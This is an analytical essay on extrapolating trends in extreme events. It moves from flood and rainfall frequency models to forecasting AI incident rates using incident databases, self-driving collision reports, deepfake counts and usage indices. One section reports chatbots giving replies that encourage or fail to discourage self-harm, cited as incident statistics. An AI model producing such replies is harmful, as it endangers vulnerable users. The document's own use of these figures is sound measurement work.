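A design life level is only as reliable as the trend it extrapolates. At Manjimup, the 5% level for 2011–2060 is 121 mm of rain in a day, with a standard error of 36 mm. That standard error assumes that the location parameter follows a straight line, which falls to less than half its 1929 value by 2060. Rootzén and Katz note that a straight line and a curve may be almost indistinguishable within a record but give quite different projections.

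### When a trend is worth fitting

Whether to include a trend depends on how much data there is. A forecast's expected squared error is the sum of unpredictable noise, the variance from estimating the parameters, and the squared bias from leaving something out. The trade-off between bias and variance shifts with the length of the record, so the best level of complexity rises with the sample size, as *Forecasting* (2020) notes.

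One can work out the break-even point exactly for a straight-line trend. Suppose each year's value is a constant plus b times the year, plus an independent error with standard deviation σ. An analyst with n years of data wants to forecast the value h years after the middle of the record.

If the analyst uses the plain average, the forecast misses the change since the middle of the record, so the squared bias is b²h². If the analyst fits the line, there is no bias, but an error in the slope is multiplied by h, which adds h² × SE² to the variance. SE is the standard error of the slope, its typical estimation error. Everything else is the same for both forecasts. The trend forecast is therefore better only if

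b² × h² > h² × SE²

The h² cancels, so the trend is worth fitting only if the true slope is larger than its standard error, however far ahead the forecast looks. For n evenly spaced years,

SE ≈ σ × √(12/n³)

With 50 annual peaks, a river's typical flood must have changed by about half the standard deviation of its yearly peaks (0.49σ over the whole record, or 0.0098σ per year) before a fitted line improves on the average. With 100 years the requirement drops to about a third of a standard deviation, and with only ten it exceeds a full one. Manjimup easily meets the requirement, since its slope is more than three times its standard error. *How useful is a wrong model?* (2026) gives a more general version of this result, which is that a simple, wrong model beats the noisy data as long as its squared bias is smaller than the noise it removes.

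This is a lower threshold than statistical significance, which requires an estimated slope of about two standard errors. If the true slope equals the break-even value, a test at the 5% level detects it only 17% of the time. Many trends that fail the test would still improve a forecast, which supports Milly and colleagues' warning against reading a non-significant result as evidence of no change.

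The rule is hard to apply, however, because it depends on the true slope and the analyst has only an estimate. A steep slope fitted to a short record may be mostly error, which is Serinaldi and Kilsby's main objection to inferring trends from the flood record alone. The analyst needs some other reason to think the slope is large, such as physics, a climate model or evidence from nearby rivers.

A compromise is to use part of the trend. The method in *Improving the expected accuracy of forecasts of future climate* (2009) multiplies the predicted change by a factor k between 0 and 1. For a straight line, the expected error is smallest when

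k = b² / (b² + SE²)

At the break-even point, k is one half and the added error is half of what either extreme would give. The analyst still has to guess b to calculate k, but a rough guess does less harm than it would in an all-or-nothing choice.

The rule also assumes that the trend continues. Suppose an analyst fits a line to 50 years of data and forecasts 25 years past the end, but the trend stops on the last day of the record. The line predicts 25 years of change that never happen, while the plain average misses the 25 years of change between the middle of the record and its end. The two biases are equal in size, but the line also carries the error in its estimated slope, so its expected error is larger however steep the past trend was.

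Persistence raises the bar further, because slow swings make the estimated slope less reliable. With a Hurst coefficient H, the standard error is approximately

SE ≈ σ × √(36(1 − H)/(1 + H)) × n^(H−2)

This reduces to the earlier formula when H is 0.5. With H at 0.8, the value that Serinaldi, Kilsby and Lombardo used in their simulation, the change needed over 50 years rises from 0.49σ to about 0.9σ. Doubling the record length divides the standard error by 2.8 if years are independent, but only by 2.3 if H is 0.8.

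### Pooling river gauges

Hydrologists can rarely wait another 50 years for more data, so they use data from other sites as well. If k gauges share the same underlying trend and their errors are independent, averaging their estimated slopes divides the standard error by √k, so sixteen gauges would cut it to a quarter.

Gauges in the same region do not have independent errors, since one storm can flood several rivers. If the errors at any two gauges have correlation r, then k gauges are worth only

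k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. With r at 0.3, fifty gauges are worth about three, and no number of additional gauges can push the total beyond 1/r, or 3.3. With r at 0.05, the same fifty are worth more than fourteen. A few distant gauges can therefore be more useful than many close ones, as long as they still share the trend.

Philip and colleagues give an example from the US Gulf Coast, where extreme rain flooded southern Louisiana in August 2016. The analysts used 19 stations with at least 80 years of data, separated by at least half a degree of latitude or longitude. They found the confidence interval by bootstrapping, which means refitting the model to many random resamples of the data, and they kept correlated stations together in each resample. The 19 stations held about as much information as eight independent ones. The analysts estimated that warming had made such rain 2.8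 times as likely, with an interval from 1.7 to 3.8, which excludes a ratio of 1, or no change. The slope rule requires a change of 0.39σ for a single 80-year record but only 0.14σ for eight independent records.

The two datasets for Storm Boris drew on largely the same rainfall, so their values in any year were nearly identical and the second added almost nothing to the first. Simulations from different climate models are closer to independent, but they may share biases, which averaging does not remove.

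Pooling also assumes that all the sites share the same trend. Hydrologists usually let each site have its own typical flood size but assume that floods grow by the same proportion everywhere. If one river in the group has gained a reservoir and another a city, the pooled trend may be estimated precisely but still be wrong for both rivers.

Analysts can also get more data from each site by using every event above a threshold instead of only the yearly maximum. Slater and colleagues report that changes in how often events occur are generally easier to detect than changes in their size, because the counts draw on more data. Rootzén and Katz add that using every event above the threshold may improve precision more when the odds are changing than when they are fixed. But this approach assumes that moderate and extreme events respond to the driver in the same way.

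### What an AI version would need

The design life level can be applied to AI without new mathematics. Suppose a product has a 1% chance of a severe incident this month, and that chance doubles every six months. The chance of at least one severe incident over a year is then about 22%, compared with 11% if the monthly chance stayed at 1%. The company can choose the deployment period and the acceptable risk, as a dike builder does. Estimating how fast the monthly chance is rising is much harder.

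A forecaster needs a measured driver for that. Hours of use can serve as the driver for the total number of incidents, but not for harm per use. For the latter, the candidates are computing power, scores on capability tests and the number of tools a system can operate. These have all risen together, so a model fitted to any one of them would attribute the others' effects to it, much as a temperature trend absorbs the effect of irrigation. Data from systems that differ in only one respect, such as the same model with and without a web browser, would help separate the effects of these three variables.

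Forecasters should also choose carefully what to predict. Attribution researchers mostly model the weather rather than the deaths it causes, because preparedness often changes faster than the climate. In Paris and Barcelona, excess deaths from heat more than halved after the cities adopted heat plans. AI developers change safeguards with every release, so the rate at which a system produces dangerous output is likely to be easier to model than the damage that follows.

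The number of observations matters more than the length of the record. If the incident rate grows exponentially and the incidents are independent, the standard error of the change in the natural logarithm of the rate over the whole period is about √(12/N), where N is the number of incidents. A doubling changes the logarithm by 0.69, so forecasters need about 25 independent incidents per doubling before a fitted trend beats a constant rate, and about 100 before the estimated change reaches two standard errors. At 2% growth a year, the odds of a flood take 35 years to double, and a single gauge records 35 annual peaks in that time. If an AI incident rate doubles in six months, the 25 incidents have to occur within those six months.

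Severe incidents are too rare to meet that requirement, especially since repeated reports of one fault count only once. Forecasters could also count milder failures and near misses, but they would have to assume that these grow at the same rate as severe incidents. They could also query a model many times and fit an extreme-value curve to the results, which gives them as many observations as they can pay for.

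Pooling across AI products would help only if the products fail for partly different reasons. Ten applications built on the same model are more like the two Storm Boris datasets than like 19 rain stations. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the ten provide less information than two independent systems would. Products built on models from different developers should be more informative, though similar training data and methods may still give them common faults. A forecaster can check for this by seeing whether different products' incident rates tend to jump in the same weeks.

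## Tests of flood models on years held back

Adding a trend to a flood model always lets it match the existing record at least as closely, because the analyst has one more number to adjust. To test whether the trend also improves predictions, hydrologists use a split-sample test, in which they fit each model to one part of a record and score its predictions on the rest.

### Three forecasts for 1,250 American rivers

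Luke, Vrugt and colleagues (2017), in *Predicting nonstationary flood frequencies*, ran this test on 1,250 records of annual flood peaks in the United States. They fitted log-Pearson Type III curves to the first half of each record and compared three ways of predicting the second half. Suppose a river's typical flood rose from 100 to 120 cubic meters per second during the first half. The stationary model averages over those years and predicts 110 for the second half. The extrapolated trend continues from 120 to 140. The updated stationary model takes the fitted trend's value at the end of the first half, 120, and predicts that level throughout the second half.

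The stationary model predicted best overall, and the extrapolated trend was rarely the best of the three. But where physical changes to the watershed had influenced the floods in the first half, the updated stationary model clearly did better than the other two. The study recommends the updated model for estimating current flood risk in such watersheds.

*Flood Risk Analysis Using Non-Stationary Models* (Luke, Sanders and colleagues, 2015), an earlier version of the work, covered 1,548 records but compared only the stationary model and the trend model. The stationary model predicted better in about 70% of the records that showed a trend, but the trend model always did better in trending records longer than 55 years. The trend model also improved markedly when the researchers identified changing rivers by the runoff coefficient, the share of rainfall that reaches the river, rather than by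 flood peaks. Some of the trend model's success may have come from getting the latest level right, which the updated stationary model does without extrapolating.

Vogel and Kroll (2020) similarly consider it imperative to update design estimates where documented changes in land use or water infrastructure have altered a river, but they advise against nonstationary models when the flow record is the only evidence. Some official studies already produce updated estimates. *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis Using Regression in the North-Central United States*, published by the US Geological Survey, adjusts the 1% flood to the conditions of 2020. Of 153 candidate gauges, 137 met the assumptions for an adjustment based on time and 98 met those for one based on precipitation, temperature or snowfall. Where both methods applied, they gave similar estimates.

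### Brazilian floods and rainfall

A measured variable that causes floods should predict them better than the calendar year does. Anzolin, Chaffe and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Using climate information as covariates to improve nonstationary flood frequency analysis*, using 379 Brazilian flood records and five covariates: annual temperature, the El Niño cycle, annual rainfall, the year's heaviest rainfall and the year's highest soil moisture. The nonstationary model did better when the floods correlated significantly with the covariate in both the training years and the full record. Covariates based on rainfall gave the best predictions.

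The second condition depends on the full record, which includes the years held back, so a forecaster at the end of the training period can't check it. The result shows that a covariate helps if its link to floods lasts, but the forecaster must judge whether it will. A planner would also have to forecast the rainfall.

A later test on rainfall shows how much the scoring method matters. In *Nonstationary frequency analysis of extreme precipitation* (2024), Anzolin, de Oliveira and colleagues used 358 records from southern Brazil, each at least 40 years long. They fitted extreme-value distributions to the first 30 years of each record and scored the same three forecasts on the rest.

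The test used two scores. The continuous ranked probability score measures how far a predicted distribution lies from the observed rainfall, and was calculated here from the single best-fitting set of parameters. The Bayes factor compares the probabilities that two models gave to the held-back data, averaged over all the parameter values that were plausible given the first 30 years. An uncertain slope therefore counts against a model under the Bayes factor but not under the continuous ranked probability score.

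| Score | Records | Stationary best | Updated stationary best | Extrapolated trend best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked probability score | All 358 | 14% | 21% | 65% |
| Ranked probability score | Persistent trend | 7% | 45% | 48% |
| Bayes factor | All 358 | 56% | 44% for these two together | |
| Bayes factor | Persistent trend | 27% | 57% | 16% |

Anzolin and colleagues trust the Bayes factor more, because the other score tends to favor the more complex model even when a record has no significant trend. That seems right for forecasting, where the slope is uncertain. The results in the last row are particularly bad for extrapolation. That row covers records with "persistent" trends, which show up in both the first 30 years and the full record. These cases suit extrapolation best, but it was the best choice in only about one in six of them.

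### Why the latest level often predicts best

Most of this pattern follows from the rule that a fitted line beats the plain average only if the true slope is larger than the standard error of the estimated slope. The updated stationary model falls between the two because it uses the slope only to move the estimate from the middle of the fitting years to their end.

Suppose the two halves of a record have n years each, and the analyst wants to predict the middle of the second half. The extrapolated trend multiplies any error in the slope by n years, while the updated model multiplies it by n/2, so the resulting squared error is a quarter as large. In the table, 1 is the squared error that the slope error adds to the extrapolated trend's prediction, and s is the true slope divided by its standard error.

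| Forecast | Added error if the trend continues | Added error if the trend stops after the first half |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary | s² | s²/4 |
| Updated stationary | s²/4 + 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Extrapolated trend | 1 | s²/4 + 1 |

If the trend continues, the stationary forecast has the smallest error when s is below about 0.58, and the extrapolated trend is best when s is above about 1.73. Between those values the updated model is best, even though it wrongly assumes that the river stops changing after the fitting period. With 50 fitting years, that range corresponds to a change of about 0.28 to 0.85 standard deviations of the yearly peaks. If the trend stops, the updated model beats the stationary one when s is above 1.

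Most rivers in the American test probably had weak trends, which favors the stationary model. A watershed that a city has paved over has changed a lot, but the change may well slow down, which favors the updated one.

Yu, Cohn and Stedinger (2015), in *Estimating Non-stationary Flood Risk in a Changing Climate*, reached a similar threshold by simulating and resampling flood records to estimate the 100-year flood 25 and 50 years ahead. A model given the true slope had the smallest error, but analysts don't know the true slope. They recommended estimating the slope from the record only for trends of at least 0.5% a year, which is about 28% over 50 years.

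Estimated trend slopes are also unstable. Griffin, Vesuviano and Stewart (2019), in *Have trends changed over time?*, fitted models to British rivers with little human disturbance, then extended the records a year at a time. Stationary estimates tended to settle as data accumulated, but a single new year could greatly change the nonstationary ones. For rainfall, Iliopoulou and Koutsoyiannis (2020), in *Projecting the future of rainfall extremes*, moved a test window through long daily records and predicted 30-year values of annual maxima, totals and other indices. Simple averages predicted better than linear trends. Koutsoyiannis was already a leading critic of nonstationary models, but researchers with no such position to defend have reported similar results.

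Another advantage of the stationary model is that it fits a wider curve to a record that drifts, and this curve covers some of the later drift. Anzolin and colleagues found this in their rainfall data.

### How much of the past to keep

The simplest way to update an estimate is to discard old data. In *Single Shift Segmentation Improves Moderate Flood Estimates under Nonstationary Conditions*, Berton and Rahmani (2025) examined records of more than 100 years from 84 US gauges. They searched each record for a change point, split it there and fitted a separate curve to each part. Using the part with the least remaining change gave more reliable estimates for floods up to the 25-year level.

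The later years gave the highest flood estimates at most of the 18 gauges on nearly undisturbed rivers, a pattern Berton and Rahmani attribute to climate. At several of the 66 gauges on more disturbed rivers, the earlier years gave the highest estimates. The paper's evidence is about how well the models fit each segment of a record, so it supports splitting a record to describe present conditions more than it supports any forecast of the next decades.

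The limit of 25 years is about what one would expect, since a 40-year segment contains on average 1.6 floods above the 25-year level and only 0.4 above the 100-year level. For the same reason, two other studies reached different conclusions about the value of recent data. Blum (2019) used simulations informed by 174 US gauges to study a measure of drought, the level that a river's lowest seven-day flow of the year falls below in one year out of ten. When a test detected a trend, keeping only the latest 30 years reduced error and bias. Yu and colleagues found that the same 30-year rule often gave poor estimates of the 100-year flood. Thirty years should contain about three one-in-ten-year droughts but probably no 100-year flood.

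### Two Texas rivers

An analyst who accepts that a river has changed still has to choose how to model the change. *Nonstationary Flood Frequency Analysis for Urban Watersheds Using Open-Source Bayesian Software* (Smith, Skahill and Margo, 2026) fits four models to the flood record at O.C. Fisher Reservoir in west Texas, where floods have become smaller. Measurements there start in 1916, and historical evidence extends the record back to 1853. The paper compares the models on three scores that reward a close fit and penalize extra parameters. Lower scores are better.

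| Model for the typical flood | Parameters | AIC | BIC | DIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 | 1061.4 | 1069.4 | 1051.8 |
| Straight line | 4 | 1044.6 | 1055.3 | 1034.1 |
| Single step | 5 | 1054.2 | 1067.5 | 1029.1 |
| Sine wave | 6 | 1044.3 | 1060.3 | 1026.8 |

The sine wave has the best AIC and DIC. Smith and colleagues say it also has the best BIC, but in their own figures the straight line's BIC is lower. They still rejected the sine wave. It repeats every 50 to 60 years, which matches neither the El Niño cycle (2 to 7 years) nor the Pacific Decadal Oscillation (10 to 20 years). A planner who trusted it would expect large floods to return as the cycle repeated.

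The step has documented causes. Mesquite and juniper spread across the basin and drew water from the soil, while farmers pumped groundwater for irrigation. Water tables fell by more than 100 feet in places between the 1930s and 1960s, and flow at one point on the river dropped to less than 22% of its earlier level despite slightly more rain. Smith and colleagues therefore chose the step, although its DIC was 2.3 points worse, a difference they considered minimal.

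Their case against the wave is convincing, but their case for the step is weaker. The step's AIC is 10 points worse than that of either the line or the wave, and brush that spreads over decades would not obviously cause a sudden change. The physical evidence shows that the river's level is lower now, whichever curve best describes the change.

The estimated 100-year flood falls from 947 cubic meters per second under the stationary model to 444 under the step model. Smith and colleagues suggest that the dam's operators could therefore use some of its flood storage for water supply. That plan depends on the brush and the pumping continuing to reduce floods.

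At Brays Bayou in Houston, the same method found a jump in the typical flood around 1968, close to the start of the city's most intensive growth. The two-year flood is now 511 cubic meters per second, compared with 346 under the stationary model. Paving increased the typical flood but also made floods more alike, because runoff from concrete depends less on how wet the soil was beforehand. These effects cancel out for the largest floods, so the 100-year flood is nearly the same, at 996 compared with 993 under the stationary model. A stationary estimate may therefore be good enough for designing a dam but seriously wrong for designing storm drains.

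### What held-back years leave open

These tests show which model would have worked during a period of slow change. If the trend continues with s equal to 4, the added error in the error table is 16 for the stationary model, 4.25 for the updated one and 1 for the extrapolated trend, which would reverse the ranking from the American rivers. If change speeds up after the record ends, even the extrapolated trend will underestimate it. Anzolin and colleagues warn that if the trend persists, an updated model is very unlikely to stay accurate for about 30 years, and extrapolation may be safer for design.

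Held-back periods of 10 to 50 years also provide little evidence about the 100-year flood, so a model can predict ordinary floods well and still be wrong about extreme ones. The scores don't reflect that overestimating a flood wastes money, while underestimating one can lead to a dam failing. *Preparing for what?*, a dissertation from the University of California, Irvine, concludes that forecasting changes in extremes adds so much uncertainty that engineers should rely on extra safety factors and decisions they can adapt later. Yu and colleagues found that adding 25% to the 100-year flood often gave an inaccurate estimate, but a safety factor can protect people even when the estimate is inaccurate.

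### How long a current AI rate stays useful

For AI incidents, these results support estimating the current rate from recent data and assuming it stays constant only for a short time. Because a model release may change the rate, a forecaster should normally count only the incidents since the latest release.

The length of the window matters because even recent data go out of date when the rate is rising quickly. The table gives the typical error in the estimate of today's rate if use is constant, incidents are independent and the incident rate doubles every four months. The error includes both random variation and the bias from old data.

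| Data used | Today's rate is 40 incidents a month | Today's rate is 4 incidents a month |
|---|---|---|
| Last month | 17% | 49% |
| Last 4 months | 29% | 35% |
| Last 12 months | 58% | 59% |

One month of data is best when incidents are frequent. When they are rare, the forecaster needs about four months, and the estimate is usually too low. Severe incidents may be so rare that no window of data gives a usable estimate, as with the 100-year flood.

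Even a perfect estimate of today's rate soon expires. If the rate doubles every D months, holding it fixed for t months makes it wrong by a factor of

2^(t/D)

With a doubling time of four months, a rate held fixed is off by a factor of 1.2 after one month, 1.7 after three, 2.8 after six and 8 after twelve. A forecaster who can tolerate an error of a factor of 1.5 can therefore hold the rate for a little over two months. If the odds of a flood grow by 2% a year, the same forecaster can hold the rate for about 20 years.

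If the growth stops today, a forecast that extrapolates the doubling will be too high by the same factors. The held rate and the extrapolated rate therefore work best as low and high forecasts. After a month they differ by a factor of only 1.2, so it hardly matters which one a developer uses. After a year they differ by a factor of 8, and a developer deciding how many safeguards to build would need some evidence about what is driving the growth.

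The formula also assumes that the rate changes smoothly. A new release can change it in a day, so a rate measured on the old model a week ago may already be out of date.

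## What the records of AI incidents can and cannot show

Estimating the current rate of incidents requires a record of past ones, which hydrologists get from streamgauges. For AI, the main public records are the AI Incident Database, run by a nonprofit with the help of volunteers, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), and both rely mainly on news reports.

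### How a harm becomes a record

The AI Incident Database accepts reports from anyone and covers alleged harms and near harms involving AI systems. Most contributors send in news articles they happened to read, and human editors decide whether each article describes a new incident or belongs with an existing one. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 123 named contributors had supplied 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions by mid-2026.

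The OECD's monitor is largely automatic. A news platform groups articles about the same event, and a language model labels each group as an incident, a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to harm) or neither. Articles that appear more than four days apart may become separate entries, so a case that lawsuits and follow-up stories keep in the news for years can have more than one entry. When Mengesha and colleagues searched the monitor for US cases of chatbots contributing to self-harm, they found 77 matching entries for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles, three cases remained.

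A harm has to pass six filters before it enters either database. Someone must notice it, recognize that an AI system contributed to it, make a record that survives, and tell somebody who reports it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. Small changes at each filter compound. If half of the harms reaching each filter passed it, one in 64 would enter the database. If 60% passed, about one in 21 would, so the count would roughly triple with no change in the amount of harm.

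Companies seldom report AI incidents themselves. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) merged three public databases into 9,001 distinct incidents from January 2016 to September 2026. It could match 1,901 of these to companies that file reports with US securities regulators, and those companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Detection inside companies is also incomplete. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

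The recorded harms are not a representative sample. If a chatbot gives an American user a shocking answer that goes viral, the case will probably be in both databases within days. Mengesha and colleagues contrast this with a credit-scoring model that penalizes certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English. The model may harm far more people, but no single victim has the money to sue and no journalist writes about it.

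### How fast the counts are growing

Editors of the AI Incident Database number incidents in the order they add them. In mid-November 2026, the highest number on its home page was 1828. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026), a quarterly series on the database's blog, gives the number ranges for some earlier periods, and the rest can be worked out by subtraction.

| Period | Incident numbers | New numbers | Per month |
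|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025–January 2026 | 1254–1361 | 108 | 36 |
| February–April 2026 | 1362–1470 | 109 | 36 |
| May–July 2026 | 1471–1618 | 148 | 49 |
| August–mid-November 2026 | 1619–1828 | 210 | 60 |

Nearly a third of the incident numbers were assigned within about the past year. But the table shows when editors added incidents, not when the incidents happened. Atherton explains that editors added some of the May–July batch while working through older reports, including a large collection from Kosovo.

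Yearly totals are also rising. Booth (2026), a reporter at *TIME*, writes that the database's reported incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The total for 2025 was 362, according to the Stanford AI Index 2026, which Globaia cites. None of these totals is final, because editors keep adding incidents to past years.

The OECD's monitor is larger and also growing quickly. Mengesha and colleagues counted 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in mid-2026, a total of 14,530 entries. The OECD listed about 18,935 in the second week of November and about 19,565 in early December. But the OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. The press is writing more about AI, and some of the extra articles describe harm.

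The kinds of incident have also changed. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies entries in the AI Incident Database, about half of reported incidents now involve systems that generate video, voices or images. The share it attributes to a system's lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year since 2021. A forecaster who extrapolates from the total is therefore mostly extending a trend in fakes and fraud, which may be of little use in estimating the risk from a medical chatbot or a self-driving car.

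### Three unknowns in one count

In symbols, the expected number of reports (N) is use (E) times harm per use (h) times the share of harms that people report (r):

N = E × h × r

Suppose reports double in a year in which use also doubles. The product h × r has stayed the same. Perhaps neither factor changed, or perhaps the system became twice as safe while the press became twice as likely to report an incident. If incidents occur independently, both explanations predict the same distribution of counts, so even a very long record could not distinguish them.

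Usage logs would supply E, but they would not separate h from r. Mengesha and colleagues rely on trends because a constant reporting share r, however small, cancels out when one year's count is divided by another's. Their approach therefore depends largely on r staying constant, and their main example suggests that it may not.

That example concerns conversations in which US users sought help with suicidal thoughts or self-harm. The harm is a reply that encourages such thoughts or fails to discourage them. The estimates rest on two OpenAI figures. About 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have such conversations, and the share of undesired replies fell from roughly 60% in 2024 to 8% by late 2025. Mengesha and colleagues applied both figures to all chatbots.

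| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations on the subject | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Harmful replies | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful replies per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |

All the rows but the last suggest that each conversation became safer while the total number of harmful replies grew. Someone looking only at the last row would conclude that chatbots had become much more dangerous. For the rows to be consistent, the number of database entries per harmful reply must have risen by a factor of about 3.6.

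These estimates are rough. Other companies' chatbots may behave worse than OpenAI's, and OpenAI judged its own replies. Half of the 12 entries for 2025 are safety tests or general accounts, not individual cases. The individual cases mostly involve deaths or injuries, which are far rarer than bad replies, so part of the increase per harmful reply could reflect worse outcomes. When Mengesha and colleagues simulated the uncertainty in their inputs, use rose and harm per use fell in 59% of the runs. Both rose in 10%, and the rest were inconclusive.

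A second database can give a partial estimate of r. Suppose one database records 200 incidents in a year, another records 300, and 60 appear in both. The second database then contains 60 of the 200 incidents in the first, or 30%. If it also contains 30% of all incidents, the true total is 300 / 0.3 = 1,000. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many cases of a disease go undetected. It assumes that the two sources collect incidents independently. AI incident databases draw on many of the same newspapers, so their overlap is too large and the estimated total is too low. The estimate also misses harms that no journalist would cover, because they have no chance of appearing in either database.

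### Self-driving cars, where a better record exists

California requires companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report every collision within ten days and their autonomous mileage every year, and penalizes those that don't. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses these reports to check how well the AI Incident Database tracks events on the road.

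Abraham and colleagues' database sample has 75 self-driving incidents from July 2014 to February 2025, and they compared its later years with the mandatory reports from January 2019 onward. The correlation between the monthly counts was 0.12, where 1 would mean they moved in perfect step and 0 that they were unrelated. Because press reports can lag behind collisions, they also shifted one series by up to six months in either direction. The highest correlation, at a two-month lag, was only 0.20, and none of the correlations was statistically significant.

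Abraham and colleagues also sorted each month into one of six phases adapted from epidemiology, such as "rapid expansion" or "endemic and mitigated", using the level of incidents and its recent slope. The two records gave the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Full agreement was impossible because the database had no incidents in more than half the months, while California received at least one collision report every month. Abraham and colleagues count 85 months, but the dates they give span only 74, so either the count or the dates must be wrong. This error is unlikely to hide a strong relationship between the records.

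Press coverage can make incidents seem more frequent when they are becoming rarer. In October 2023, Cruise suspended its robotaxis after one struck a pedestrian and dragged the person along the road. Cruise's mandatory collision reports fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the number of incidents in the database rose slightly over the following six months because the suspension was big news. A regulator relying on the database might have concluded that the suspension had failed.

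Interpreting the number of incidents also requires a measure of exposure. Between December 2020 and November 2024, companies drove 23.4 million autonomous miles in California, and the database recorded 39 incidents, or 1.67 per million miles. The fitted trend roughly halves this rate over the four years, but a slope at least that steep would appear 27% of the time even if the rate were constant. Abraham and colleagues conclude that growing deployment, rather than growing danger, explains the number of incidents. Their data are compatible with that conclusion but don't establish it. Because the incidents come from several states and the miles only from California, a company that expanded to Arizona would appear to become more dangerous. Dividing California's collision reports by California's miles would avoid this problem.

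Abraham and colleagues propose that panels of experts should interpret incident data, as public-health agencies do with incomplete case counts. By reading the individual reports, they identified Waymo's first incident in 2016, the arrival of Cruise in 2022 and its departure in 2023 as the important changes in California. This is a sensible use of the database, because the reports contain more detail than any count. But it is weak evidence for expert panels, because they already knew the history when they read the reports. A real test would ask specialists who had not seen the collision reports to work out when the changes happened.

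### Deepfakes, where no better record exists

No regulator counts deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio), and nobody knows how many people make them. Abraham and colleagues studied 296 deepfake incidents from March 2017 to September 2025. They used the number of "stars" given to eight deepfake tools on GitHub, a code-sharing site, as a stand-in for exposure. They halved each star's weight every 24 months to allow for old tools falling out of use. They measured attention by the number of Google searches for "deepfake". They regressed the monthly incident counts on these two series and a smooth curve over time to get an expected count for each month, then used an algorithm to search for change points in the difference between the actual and expected counts.

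The algorithm detected a lasting shift in March 2022. Over the remaining 43 months, the difference averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean. The adjusted series changed before the raw counts, which stayed near zero through 2022 and rose sharply only in 2023. This does not show that the adjusted series would have given an early warning, because the algorithm used more than three years of later data to locate the shift.

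The finding holds under several changes to the method, including different half-lives for the stars. It is less secure under a finer search, which puts the main jump in January 2023, when the raw counts also rose. In that search, the adjusted series is also almost back to its average in the period starting in February 2025, although the database recorded 13.2 incidents a month then, the most of any period. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that deepfakes might have become less harmful per tool, or that the number of stars might have grown faster than the number of incidents.

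The star counts also strongly affect the adjusted series in earlier years. From the period ending in June 2020 to the next, incidents rose from 0.2 to 0.3 a month, but the adjusted series fell by about 0.8 standard deviations. People can star a tool without using it. There is good evidence that deepfake incidents rose to a higher level and stayed there, but much weaker evidence that harm per use rose.

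### Incidents compared with usage

Car safety researchers divide deaths by miles driven. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) tried to build a similar measure for the most capable general-purpose AI systems. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI, and several co-authors work for insurers or brokers. They have an interest in finding that AI is becoming more reliable, since customers and investors would then be more likely to believe that insurers can cover it.

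The incident index combined four series: entries in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and enforcement figures, such as banned accounts, from OpenAI and from Anthropic. The usage index combined the numbers of ChatGPT and Gemini users, daily ChatGPT messages, the amount of text that models processed, and business spending on AI models, which was counted twice. Each index was the average of its series, with each series set to 1 in 2023 where data existed.

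By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so incidents had grown by about 100% a year and usage by about 350% a year. Over those two years, the ratio of incidents to usage fell to 19.6% of its 2023 level, a decline of about 56% a year.

The fall in the ratio does not depend on any one series. Trout and colleagues recalculated the ratio after dropping each series and each pair of series, and it fell in 44 of 45 cases. The exception came when they dropped both the database and the lawsuits, leaving only the companies' enforcement figures, which are mostly missing for 2023. The size of the fall is less certain, since leaving out one series at a time gave 2025 ratios from 11.2% to 30.9%.

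Only one comparison uses incidents and usage from the same company. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's enforcement actions and reports grew 5.1-fold while daily ChatGPT messages grew 5.8-fold, so actions and reports per message fell by only about 12%. Better detection may have raised the number of actions, in which case harm per message fell by more than 12%. Even so, the difference between 12% and 56% a year shows how much the result depends on what is counted.

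In the count model, this ratio estimates h × r, not h alone. Trout and colleagues suspect that the press covers a shrinking share of AI failures as they become routine, which would lower the ratio even if AI became no safer. If r halved over the two years, harm per use would have fallen by about 61% instead of 80%. The companies' figures have the opposite bias, because they rise with spending on detection and include misuse that the companies stopped.

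Estimates of usage are uncertain too. Reasoning models process much more text to answer the same question, and Google's figures include the AI summaries in its searches. The usage index mostly reflects consumers, while the report is mainly about businesses that deploy AI agents. Businesses also have reasons not to disclose failures. Trout and colleagues describe the result as directional, and three yearly data points are too few for a statistical test. The result is still reasonable evidence that usage is growing faster than recorded incidents, but it does not show how much total harm there is or whether the worst incidents are becoming worse.

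### Forecasting next year's count

Even an accurate record of a fast-growing rate can mislead a forecaster who uses it as a base rate. Suppose that a company now has one incident a month and that the rate doubles every D months. The expected counts are

last 12 months = (D / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−12/D))

next 12 months = (D / ln 2) × (2^(12/D) − 1)

| Doubling time | Expected incidents last year | Expected incidents next year |
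|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 4 | 65 |
| 4 months | 5 | 40 |
| 6 months | 6 or 7 | 26 |

With a doubling time of four months, the company has had about 5 incidents in the past year and should expect about 40 in the next. Repeating last year's total would give a forecast of 5, and holding today's rate fixed would give 12. The past count also gives almost no help in choosing among the three doubling times. When the expected count is 5, chance commonly moves the actual count by two in either direction, and that range covers the counts expected under all three. By the rule that a trend needs about 25 independent incidents per doubling, the forecaster would need about 75 incidents in a year with three doublings.

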